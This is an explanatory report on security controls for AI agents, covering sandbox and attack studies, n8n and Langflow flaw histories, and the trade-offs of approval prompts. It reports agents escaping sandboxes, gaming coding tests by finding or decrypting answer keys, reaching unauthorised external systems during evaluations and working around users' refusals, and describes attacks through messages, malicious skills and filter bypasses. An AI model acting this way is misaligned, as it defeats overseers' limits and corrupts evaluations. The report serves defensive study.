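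The 7.7% figure is less reliable than it looks, because Jing calculated it from a software model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised operations against the real sandbox, 66 gave a valid result and 5 of those (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the operations the model had predicted. Only one of the five was a real escape, which deleted a decoy file outside the working folder. Three others deleted files inside the folder, where the agent was allowed to make changes, and the agent's own temporary files had spoiled the result of the remaining one.

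Jing provides better evidence by running the same operations with the real sandbox on and off. Across 88 usable pairs, the sandbox blocked 45 operations that were allowed when it was off, and no operation was blocked only when it was off.

The complete system did worse on undisguised operations. Jing reports that it wrongly allowed 23.0% of cases, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. This figure includes operations that the gate referred to a person for approval. Jing counts these as allowed because an agent running unattended might approve its own request.

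When Jing broke part of the system, such as the file containing the rules, it refused to act in 28 of 32 cases. A low rate of successful attacks can also result from a fault. In one early version, a programming error made part of the gate crash on every request of a certain kind, and the system treated each crash as a refusal, which made the gate look stricter. A gate that refused every request would block every attack, so the number of harmless tasks refused matters as much as the number of attacks blocked.

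### Telling the model to ask first

Jing also tested the simplest alternative to a built-in control, a standing instruction to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra all received the same instruction, and each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable answers) and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

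Jing counted a request for approval as permission, even though the instruction required the model to ask. The 78.1% therefore measures how often the models did not refuse outright. GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation by this count, but it asked for approval in about a third of all its answers. Fewer of these operations would go ahead in a firm where someone reads and answers the requests.

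The models were also inconsistent. Each model judged each case five times, and Jing had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. Even so, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A rule in a gate gives the same answer every time and needs no model calls, whereas the models' judgements cost an average of $0.22 each.

The models refused fewer harmless tasks than the complete system did. Claude Opus 5 approved 29 of 30, and the other two approved all 30. The models judged only a sample of the cases, so their results are not exactly comparable with the system's 6 refusals out of 54. Jing ran the experiment alone on a single Windows computer, and nobody has yet repeated it on another operating system.

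### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Unlike Jing, who tested a purpose-built system, Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on agents that people already use: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They mostly kept the default settings, but they turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends.

In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was allowed to send the agent messages. In the other five, the user had installed a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every test. They used a monitor in the operating system, rather than the agent's own account, to determine whether the forbidden event, such as a change to a protected file, took place.

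Five of the attacks tested sandboxing. They tried to change the agent's program code or settings, or to read its standing instructions, environment variables or stored passwords. Some attacks did not apply to every agent, because some agents lacked the targeted feature.

| Agent | Protection during the tests | Successful sandbox attacks (of 5) | All successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No sandbox by default | 5 | 16 of 16 |
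| IronClaw | Sandbox for individual tools | 1 | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Optional sandbox, turned on | 0 | 7 of 15 |
| NemoClaw | Whole agent inside a sandbox | 1 | 11 of 16 |

The four agents differ in more than their sandboxes, so most of the differences in the last column could have other causes. The fairest comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw running inside a protective container. The container stopped four of the five sandbox attacks and prevented the agent from opening arbitrary web addresses, but the other 11 attacks still worked.

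Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. One obtained another user's private data, and the other sent messages to people the attacker had no right to contact. A sandbox around the whole agent does little to stop either, because the agent holds both users' data and is meant to send messages. Preventing these attacks requires permissions that distinguish between users and limit who the agent may message.

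Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. Most of their tests used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that readily followed instructions. When they repeated the tests on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked, and none of the sandbox attacks did. With the same model, 6 of 12 attacks worked against IronClaw.

IronClaw's sandbox stopped the same four attacks with every model the researchers tried, while OpenClaw's results changed with each model. A firm that relies on the model's refusals therefore has to test them again whenever the vendor replaces the model. The tests do not show that OpenClaw is the safer choice with a good model, because the researchers reused the original wording of the attacks and, to save money, did not rework those that GPT-5.5 resisted.

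### Defences tried on rebuilt incidents

Both of those studies assume an attacker, but most of the real incidents had none. Wang and colleagues' simulated incidents also cover ordinary mistakes. In about half of the simulations, the researchers also tested defences taken from the incident report or the vendor's later fix. For some of these, they then wrote a version in which the harmful action took a form that the defence was not designed to stop.

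The table adds up the sessions of all five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allow-lists and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

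Without defences, the harm rate was 18% to 33%, depending on the model. Checks on tool calls reduced it to about 4%. The harm rate was 28% in the adapted tests, which covered only some of the simulations.

The lower rates also reflect hindsight, because whoever wrote each defence knew what had gone wrong. A firm that writes its rules before any incident has to guess. The adapted tests are probably closer to that firm's situation, even where no attacker is involved, because an agent's new mistake will not take the form the rule describes.

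How well instructions and labels prevented harm depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna accounted for none.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used the simulations in which each model most often caused harm, at rates of 85% to 98%. When the task repeated the user's rule, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. Adding a note after each tool's output to name the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but other models still caused harm in up to 62%. Such a note could help where a firm cannot enforce a limit, but someone must know about the hazard to write it.

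### Confirmation and the people who give it

No session with confirmation ended in harm. But the "user" in these sessions was a program that approved only actions requested in the task, so the tests did not include errors from fatigue or misread requests. There were also only 27 sessions per model. By the statistical method Wang and colleagues use, even 30 sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 11%.

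Real users may be less careful. They approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that approving can become a habit, but it had an interest in that conclusion because it was explaining why it had made a mode with less manual review the default. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

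*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives independent evidence from 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. Some reports had both problems.

A careful user can also approve each step without noticing the combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that restates what the user wanted and shows what the actions would do together. For an invoice agent, such a screen could show that two payments of 450 settle a single 900 invoice, which is over the limit. People who used the screen decided faster and made fewer unsafe approvals than people who read a log with the same evidence, but the sample was too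 small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

Confirmation may also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. Wang and colleagues think the agent probably waited for an answer or the simulated user declined a step that the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 21 of 27, compared with 154 of 234 without any defence. The sessions with and without confirmation covered different simulations, so confirmation did not necessarily cause these differences.

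### Data-flow tracking

Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide what the agent may do with it. Researchers usually call it information-flow control. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how it works for agents. Software outside the model attaches a label to every piece of data, such as T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything that the model produces from several pieces gets a combined label, written with the symbol ⊔:

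label of result = label of first input ⊔ label of second input, where T ⊔ U = U

One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. In the invoice workflow, the firm's supplier list is trusted and an emailed invoice is not, so a payment request that the model writes after reading both is untrusted. If the rule for payments requires trusted data, the software blocks the request or refers it to a person.

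A second kind of label protects secrets by listing who may read the data. Suppose the manager, the bookkeeper and the auditor may read one file, and the bookkeeper, the auditor and the lawyer may read another. The agent may then send a summary of both files only to the bookkeeper and the auditor, who are on both lists.

An ordinary gate checks only the request, such as the amount and the account number. Data-flow tracking also checks what influenced the request, so changing the form of a harmful action does not make it acceptable. This probably explains why adaptation brought back so little harm in the tests by Wang and colleagues. All three harmful sessions came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The category also includes combinations of tracking with other defences, so tracking may not be the only reason for the low harm.

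The main difficulty is that labels spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Once the invoice agent has read one email, everything it writes is labelled untrusted. Some systems avoid this by hiding the email from the model that plans the work. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the email and extracts the amount. The planning model can pass this amount to a tool without seeing it.

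Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo than an undefended agent. They consider the comparison unfair because the undefended agent could do anything without asking, whereas many real products ask a person before each important action. Tracking can reduce those requests, since the software has to ask only when the labels are not enough to decide whether an action is allowed. In their tests, basic tracking cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. An agent that knew the labels and planned around them cut it by a factor of up to 1.9.

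That agent can ask a person to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. The accounts manager could do the same with an invoice, but would have to read all of it, because a hidden instruction would become trusted along with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals the agent would need and assumed a person would grant them, so they did not test how well people check documents before vouching for them.

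*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current tracking methods also add substantial running time, which limits their use where the agent has to respond quickly. Trust labels do not help when the agent mishandles trusted data. The Replit deletion involved no text from strangers, so every label could have been correct.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

Averaging the three studies' results into a single figure for how much the controls help would not make sense, because their rates estimate different kinds of quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately.

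| | Jing | Pirch and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study counts | Decisions on a proposed action | Attacks on an agent | Whole sessions |
| What counts as a failure of the control | The system permits the action | The attack works in at least one of three attempts | The session ends in harm |
| Where the harmful action comes from | The researcher supplies it | An attacker asks for it or plants it in a skill | The agent chooses it during a task, with or without an attacker |

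The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. If an attack works with probability p each time, the chance that it works at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 30% of the time would succeed at least once in about 66% of tests with three attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests) that compared a method given 392 attempts at each request with a method given one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success on each attempt becomes a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

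Scoring errors can also distort a rate. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems with the same true attack rate of 50% appear to have rates of 46% and 60% because the software that judges the answers makes different mistakes on each. In Jing's study, the model of the sandbox wrongly treated five read-only tasks as attempts to change files. After Jing reviewed each case and corrected these errors, the measured share of harmless tasks refused fell from 20.4% to 11.1%.

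The choice of cases matters as well. Jing deliberately collected operations that are hard for a filter to recognise, and Wang and colleagues put a hazard into every incident session. Neither set reflects an ordinary week in an accounts department. The harm that a firm can expect from one task depends on three separate chances:

chance of harm = chance that the task contains a hazard × chance that the agent then takes the harmful step × chance that the controls let it through

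Jing measured only the last of these, because the test supplied the harmful action. Wang and colleagues' sessions with defences combine the last two. None of the three studies measured how often hazards occur in real work, and that rate differs from firm to firm. If an invoice agent can reach only a copy of the accounting database, a sandbox can prevent little further harm, but the same sandbox could prevent serious harm at a firm whose agent could otherwise reach the live database.

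## What happened when tools were secured after an incident?

Vendors often add security controls only after someone has reported a flaw or an agent has caused damage. Some fixes address only the reported problem, while others turn on an existing protection by default or move risky code behind a stronger boundary. In n8n and Langflow, patches fixed the reported flaws, but researchers and attackers later found similar ones. The strongest boundaries that n8n introduced also had flaws, though escaping them exposed less.

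### n8n's new default for code

n8n runs two kinds of code that users write. The Code node runs a program as its own step in the workflow. Expressions are short pieces of JavaScript in the fields of other nodes, which might, for example, put a supplier's name into an email. n8n secured the two at different times.

n8n changed the Code node first. Version 2.0, scheduled for stable release on 15 December 2025, ran the node's code by default in a separate process called a task runner. Task runners were already available as an option, so n8n did not invent them in response to the flaws that became public that month.

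The new default removed at least one real weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68697* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let people who could edit workflows read and write files on the server. It affected only versions before 2.0.0 in which the Code node still ran the old way. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

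The change also broke a function for evaluating expressions inside the Code node, because the task runner's secure mode does not allow it. n8n offers a setting that restores the function but turns off the runner's security measures, and n8n discourages using that setting in live systems.

### The expression filter

n8n kept running expressions in its main process, behind a filter meant to reject dangerous code. In December 2025 it fixed a flaw, present since version 0.211.0, that let anyone who could edit a workflow run commands on the server. The flaw's catalogue entry, reproduced by the security company Rapid7, describes expressions as running in a context "not sufficiently isolated" from the surrounding program.

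n8n responded by improving the filter. Arghire, in *Critical N8n Sandbox Escape Could Lead to Server Compromise*, reports that the firm Pillar Security told n8n about a way through it on 21 December. n8n released a fix two days later, and the next day Pillar found a way past that as well. Version 2.4.0 closed both routes. BeyondMachines, a security news site, describes the flaw, disclosed in February 2026, as a bypass of the original December fix.

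Pillar traced both routes to the filter's assumptions about how people write JavaScript, a language that offers other ways to write the same operation. A patch could add the newly discovered form to the filter, but could not rule out others.

Another flaw in the expression filter became public on 27 January 2026, according to GCVE's public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-1470* (2026). Researchers at the software-security company JFrog found it, along with a flaw in the sandbox for Python code. The filter flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to SC Media's *Two n8n sandbox escape vulnerabilities allow RCE*. Version 2.4.0 had closed Pillar's two routes but was still vulnerable to this flaw.

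Attackers needed an account with permission to edit workflows to exploit any of these flaws. But SC Media also describes a separate flaw, fixed earlier in the year, that let people without an account read files on the server. Researchers showed that this could lead to control of the whole installation.

On 25 February, n8n published fixes for several more serious flaws. One was again in the expression filter, and two others were in the task runners, which provide the isolation that n8n had just made the default.

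How much those two flaws exposed depended on where the runner was. By default, it runs on the same machine as n8n, and an escape could compromise that whole machine. In n8n's "external" mode, the runner has its own container, and an escape might affect only other tasks on the same runner. *CVE-2026-27494*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this difference for Python code, and OSV's *n8n has a Sandbox Escape in its JavaScript Task Runner* describes it for JavaScript.

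The table compares these arrangements with the isolated expression engine that n8n introduced later in 2026.

| Where the user's code ran | What an escape could lead to |
|---|---|
| In n8n's main process, behind the filter | Control of the server and the credentials stored on it |
| In a task runner on the same machine (the default) | Control of the whole machine |
| In a task runner in its own container | Access to other tasks on that runner |
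| In the isolated expression engine | A server that stops working |

The two task-runner rows are the best evidence here for a stronger boundary because they describe the same flaws under two configurations. The last row is based on a single reported flaw, and a later flaw could be worse. n8n recommends the external mode for extra security but did not make it the default in version 2.0.

### Replacing the filter

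n8n did eventually replace the weak design. Snyk's *@n8n/expression-runtime* lists releases of an isolated engine from 23 February 2026 onwards. n8n's *Expression engine* acknowledges that the old engine runs expressions "without isolation". The new one runs them in a V8 isolate, a compartment with its own memory inside the JavaScript engine. It became the server's default in version 2.35, which n8n's *Changelog* dates to 18 August 2026.

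n8n patched the filter for about eight months before it changed the default, and an isolated engine existed in some form for almost six of those months. Researchers kept finding flaws during that time. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* describes one in the old engine that let workflow editors run code on the host. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company Security Joes found another in July while testing the February fix.

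n8n's advisory on the first of these, which Corgea's *n8n* reproduces, suggested switching to the new engine as a temporary measure, but warned that this would not fully remove the risk. The new engine had its own flaw that month. According to GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026), a workflow editor could use it to put the server out of action.

The old engine is still in the product. Administrators can select it for the server, and the workflow editor uses it by default to preview expressions in the user's browser. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes another flaw in the old engine, published on 8 September, three weeks after the server's default changed. n8n plans to deprecate the engine in a future release.

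The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of how secure n8n is compared with other tools. A serious flaw in a popular product attracts researchers, and some start by testing the latest fix. No similar tool that isolated its expressions from the start has received the same scrutiny. However, the code still ran in n8n's main process after each patch, so the next flaw had the same reach.

n8n handled a newer feature differently. n8n Assistant, which arrived on n8n's cloud service in July 2026, builds and tests workflows from a user's description. Its code runs in an isolated sandbox and never on the n8n server, according to n8n, and firms that host n8n themselves have to provide a sandbox before they can use it. Since the feature was new, n8n could require a sandbox without breaking anyone's existing workflows.

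n8n has also added permissions. Since October 2026, administrators have been able to block particular nodes for a whole installation or a single project. n8n checks these rules when someone saves, publishes or runs a workflow and when an agent uses a tool, and it sends an audit event whenever it blocks a node. Only Enterprise customers get this control. Version 3, now the stable release, changed a default for everyone: n8n no longer loads unverified add-ons from outside developers unless an administrator allows them.

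### Langflow: the same weakness in different functions

In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that attackers were exploiting Langflow through a function that checks users' code. Anyone could call the function without logging in. Langflow fixed this by requiring a login, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an entry on a later flaw.

That later flaw, from March 2026, was in a different function, which builds workflows that their owners have shared with the public. The function was supposed to build only the version of the workflow stored in Langflow's database, but it also accepted Python code from strangers and ran it "with zero sandboxing". Langflow could not fix this by requiring a login again, because visitors are meant to use public workflows without one.

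The code-validation function therefore did not cause the March flaw. In both cases, the broader weakness was that a stranger could reach a function that ran submitted code with the server's access. The 2025 fix closed one route to that weakness but did not change how Langflow ran code.

In March, attackers moved against Langflow much faster than most firms could install an update. Langflow published its advisory on 17 March. About 20 hours later, attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers, according to figures from the security firm Sysdig in Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. After 24 hours they were collecting settings files and databases, which can hold passwords. Nobody had published a working example of the attack, and another security firm, Endor Labs, believes the attackers worked it out from the advisory.

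CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April, 22 days after the advisory, to deal with it. Choosing the right update took some care, because the GCVE entry's description names version 1.9.0 as the fix, while its list of affected software ends the vulnerable range at 1.8.2.

On 6 August, Singapore's government warned that attackers were exploiting another critical flaw in Langflow, which let strangers run code on default installations. The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026). A firm that had moved to 1.9.0 in the spring to escape the March flaw was still exposed. The alert does not identify the faulty function, so it is unclear whether the code-validation function was involved again.

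These warnings confirm that attacks took place, but not how many servers attackers took over or what losses resulted. A sandbox could have kept the submitted code away from the server's passwords and databases, whichever function let it in, but it would not have kept strangers from submitting code.

Langflow now limits by default who may supply custom code. It also added a sandbox that limits what the code can reach, but the sandbox is still optional.

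### Claude Code's startup flaws

By January 2026, outsiders had reported three startup flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings take effect before the user agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, as Anthropic describes it, a developer downloads someone else's project to review a change. The project includes a settings file, which can define commands that run automatically. Claude Code loaded that file as it started, so the commands ran before the developer could refuse.

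Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program wait for the user's agreement. This protects against more than blocking one harmful setting would, because nobody has to recognise which settings are dangerous, but developers still have to apply the rule to everything the program reads at startup. Anthropic does not date the individual fixes, so it is unclear whether a general rule after the first report would have prevented the other two flaws.

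The fix also depends on how the user answers the prompt. A developer who accepts every folder out of habit gets little protection, even if the prompt appears at the right moment. Anthropic advises others who build such tools to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

Anthropic also added Claude Code's sandbox after launch. Within weeks of the launch, people were paying less attention to the approval prompts. With the sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not harm, but it shows that a control added later can make a product easier to use.

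Anthropic later added an automatic mode, in which software decides which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic says this mode stops about 83% of actions in which the agent goes further than it should. About one in six still gets through, so the mode can only supplement the sandbox.

### Putting a wrapper around an existing agent

Developers can also add security around an agent without rewriting it. A wrapper runs the agent inside an environment that controls which files, network addresses and credentials the agent can reach. Docker Sandbox is a wrapper that works with many agents, while NVIDIA designed its wrapper, NemoClaw, specifically for OpenClaw.

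Pirch and colleagues give two reasons for putting security limits in a separate wrapper around an existing agent. Adding security inside the agent is difficult and error-prone. Agents designed for security from the start usually offer fewer features, and an agent's usefulness depends heavily on its range of features. A wrapper lets users keep the agent they have chosen.

OpenClaw was first released in November 2025, and by the time of the study it had more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. It was also the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, so many people were presumably unwilling to give it up. A wrapper can limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, which patching cannot fix.

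NemoClaw restricts the agent inside it to certain folders, makes some of them read-only, and keeps credentials where the agent cannot directly reach them. It was also the only one of the four agents in the study to filter network traffic across all channels. But the agent inside can still add arbitrary tools, including a substitute for one the user trusts.

In the attack tests, too, the wrapper protected files and secrets well but did little about messages the agent sent to the wrong people.

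IronClaw, whose developers made security a main goal from the start, resisted a larger share of the attacks than NemoClaw. That doesn't prove built-in security works better, because the two agents have different features.

### Changes after the 2026 evaluations

During security evaluations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026, agents reached external systems they had no authority to use. Raftari compares what the companies did next, relying mainly on their own accounts.

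Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It then described a set of changes:

- stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and a check of the environment before each test begins
- explicit instructions about which systems the agent may touch
- a check that the task can be solved
- monitors that can block a suspicious tool call, end the task and alert staff

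The isolation and the advance check strengthen the boundary itself. In Anthropic's own incidents, staff believed the tests were offline when they were not, and trying the connection beforehand would address that mistake directly. The instructions are a weaker measure because they work only if the model follows them.

Checking whether a task can be solved addresses a less obvious cause of the OpenAI agents' behaviour. Raftari links much of that behaviour to extremely difficult or unsolvable tasks combined with large allowances for reasoning. An agent that isn't allowed to give up may keep searching until it reaches something off limits. Raftari therefore recommends letting agents report that they are blocked, ask for help or stop.

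After agents misused a shared software store and caused an outage, OpenAI's staff removed the compromised installation and revoked the credentials involved. This first repair took away the access the agents had gained but left them a shared place to write. Testing resumed before OpenAI had connected the various warning signs, and agents soon created a new message board in the rebuilt store. Even the stronger sandboxes that followed the July attack failed to contain agents.

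Google had not published a technical report when Raftari wrote in September. It told reporters that its model had stopped in all three cases and that the affected organisations had been notified. The model had already gained access when it stopped, so stopping could limit further harm but not prevent the intrusion.

### What a later fix can do, and whom it reaches

After a real failure, developers know exactly which limit was missing. Replit could separate development data from live data, Railway could make every deletion reversible, and Anthropic could close the leak through its own approved domain without cutting off the service its product needs. Before those incidents, the developers would have had to guess which of many possible limits were worth adding.

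That precision is also a weakness. In tests by Wang and colleagues, tool-call checks modelled on past incidents were much less effective when the harmful action took another form. Human researchers exposed the same weakness in n8n's expression filter. Separating two databases is less vulnerable because it does not depend on recognising a particular command.

A fix also protects only the customers who receive it. When n8n announced version 2.0, it promised three more months of security updates for version 1. It kept publishing some version 1 fixes until at least September 2026, well beyond the promised period. However, the advisory on the flaw Security Joes found in July lists no corrected version 1 release, according to The Hacker News. The advisory suggests restricting access to trusted users, but only as an incomplete, short-term measure.

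Firms that stay on an old version often have the most workflows to rewrite. n8n built a tool that lists the workflows an upgrade will break, but a firm still has to change and test each one. Until it finishes, its agents, such as one that processes invoices, run under the old version's defaults.

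## What are the arguments for and against building the controls in?

Supporters say built-in controls protect people who never change a setting, cover every workflow at once and are in place before the first mistake. Critics say the controls hinder work, provide less protection than claimed and are better left to whoever runs the agent. Both sides largely agree that isolation is useful. Even the developer of a coding agent with no permission checks tells worried users to run it in a container. The two sides disagree about who should set up the protection and how much of it users should get by default.

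### Why start with the controls in place?

A control that is on by default also protects firms that have never heard of it. Many agents come with a sandbox that stays off until someone turns it on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* gives Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples. Sophos sells security products and benefits when firms worry about such gaps. But academic researchers Pirch and colleagues also found that OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default.

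The argument depends on most people keeping the settings they are given. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about agent tools, and people do change settings that annoy them, as the users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* did when they turned on automatic approval. Users have less reason to switch off a sandbox that runs in the background than a prompt that interrupts them hundreds of times. The argument from defaults is therefore stronger for sandboxes and logs than for approval prompts.

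The single checkpoint that AWS recommends also covers workflows that nobody has reviewed. If an employee builds a second agent to pay expense claims, the firm's payment limit applies to it from the first day.

The limit also applies when an agent gains new abilities. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer more than a million skills for agents, and that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. No firm can read them all, but a checkpoint can inspect the tool calls they lead to. The drawback is that a mistake in a shared rule affects every workflow at once. AWS also has a commercial interest in recommending the checkpoint, because it sells it.

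Some harm becomes permanent before a vendor can release a fix. A supplier cannot make its bank details secret again once a stranger has seen them, and a bank may be unable to recall a payment. Attackers also move quickly once a flaw is public, as they did with Langflow in March 2026.

Anthropic adds that the possible damage is growing because people give better models more access, even though those models fail less often. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Limiting access caps the damage whatever causes the failure. This argument is strongest for payments and disclosures. Deletions are often reversible, as they were at Replit and PocketOS, so a firm with separate, tested backups faces less risk from them.

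Logging has to be on before an event to record it. If the invoice firm turns on logging after a disputed payment, the bank statement will still show the transfer, but the firm may never learn which email the agent had read or which rule allowed the payment. A later patch cannot supply the missing records. This argument for built-in logging does not depend on users' habits or attackers' skill. The main drawback of logging is reduced privacy.

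### Human approval as the main alternative

A vendor can let the agent attempt anything and have a person approve each important step. Claude Code started this way. The approach is simple to build, works for any task and leaves the decision with someone who knows the task's purpose. Anthropic thought it would work because most Claude Code users are developers, who can read a command and judge the risk.

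In practice, users approved about 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic says that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. (Another Anthropic post puts the approval rate at 97%.)

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers better evidence than an approval rate because it also measures effort. Over time, people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it and commented 28% less. Reviewers who had simply learned that the code was good might have approved more of it, but they would have kept inspecting it as closely. According to the paper, habit is therefore the more likely explanation, though the study can't rule out that some of the reduced effort was sensible.

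*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit, tiredness or deadline pressure. Refusing didn't always help either. When one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A sandbox blocks access to a file whichever approach the agent tries, instead of blocking a single action as a refusal does.

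*Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. The accounts manager could then approve a draft quickly and take more time over a payment.

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with a sandbox that cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. Having fewer prompts makes careful review more feasible, but the figure does not show that users judged the remaining ones any better.

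Its other measure, the automatic mode, misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps, but blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. Without a comparable figure for people, it is hard to say whether the mode does better or worse than a tired human reviewer.

Experienced users of Claude Code compromise by watching its work and stepping in when it goes wrong. They let it approve its own actions about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic warns that this requires technical skill and attention, and that it becomes harder when commands grow more complex or several agents work at once. This approach would not suit the invoice agent, whose payments can go through in seconds.

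The companies that warn about approval fatigue have products to sell. Anthropic benefits if people run its agents for longer without stopping, AWS sells a policy gate, and NVIDIA publishes sandbox software. Still, the studies of reviewers and practitioners support the warning, and none of the three companies wants to abolish approval. AWS says approval will always have a role in critical operations. NVIDIA wants a person to approve every action that would cross the sandbox's limits, with fresh approval each time. Approval is most useful for rare exceptions, and a platform can make exceptions rare only if another control handles the routine cases.

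### Blocked work, delay and failed start-ups

Simon Willison wrote in September 2025 that having to approve almost every command is tedious and makes coding agents much less effective. These agents often solve a problem by trying many things quickly, which they can't do if they have to wait for a person each time. He says the mode that automatically approves every command is dangerous, but also key to getting the most productive results.

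This objection applies more to permission prompts than to limits on what an agent can do. Inside a good sandbox, an agent can try many wrong commands without asking for approval or damaging anything outside. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container setup for Claude Code so that people can leave it running unattended.

Sandboxes do refuse some harmless work, as Jing's tests showed. NVIDIA's red team suggests limiting this with several levels of strictness. For the invoice agent, they could look like this:

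- **Never allowed, even with approval:** reading the firm's password files.
- **Always allowed:** reading and writing in the folder for the current batch, except for the agent's own settings.
- **Allowed as a named exception:** reading one shared file of exchange rates.
- **Everything else:** refused unless a person approves that particular action.

Most of the agent's work then needs no approval, and a legitimate request that nobody anticipated can still be approved. However, someone has to write and maintain the lists. The sandbox also adds delay, but this is a weaker objection because the model usually takes far longer.

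Reliability can be a bigger problem than speed. When Claude Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, users had no working product and no agent to ask about the fault, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. The agent can now help users fix the virtual machine after a crash.

Verma (2026) describes the advantages of a similar split in *How to Choose the Right Sandbox for Your Agent*, a post on the blog of LangChain, which makes open-source frameworks for building agents. Developers can update the agent without rebuilding the sandbox, and code in the sandbox can't reach the agent's keys. The drawback is a short network delay each time the agent runs something.

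Critics can fairly cite Cowork as proof that strict isolation breaks things. But a firm that handles isolation itself, by putting an agent in its own virtual machine, can run into the same failures and has to solve them without the vendor's engineers.

### Unforeseen threats and false confidence

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

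Default deny is the usual answer because the designer has to list only what the task needs, not every possible threat. This works well for the program that totals invoices, which needs one folder and no network, but less well for a general assistant whose next task is unknown. NVIDIA concedes that lists suitable for every user are hard to define. Vendors should therefore expect to revise built-in controls, as Anthropic did after data left Cowork through an approved address. Even incomplete controls can reduce the damage from an unforeseen action.

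In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) calls the safeguards in other coding agents "mostly security theater". Zechner argues that once an agent can write and run code, only cutting off the network entirely would stop it from leaking data, and that would make the agent mostly useless. Lists of approved addresses don't solve the problem because there are ways around them.

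Zechner is right that these lists can fail, and the long series of flaws in n8n's filter supports the wider doubt about checks inside an application. But Zechner's argument is about data theft from a coding agent that needs the internet. The invoice program doesn't need it, and in most of the real incidents, including the PocketOS deletion, no attacker was looking for a way around the limits.

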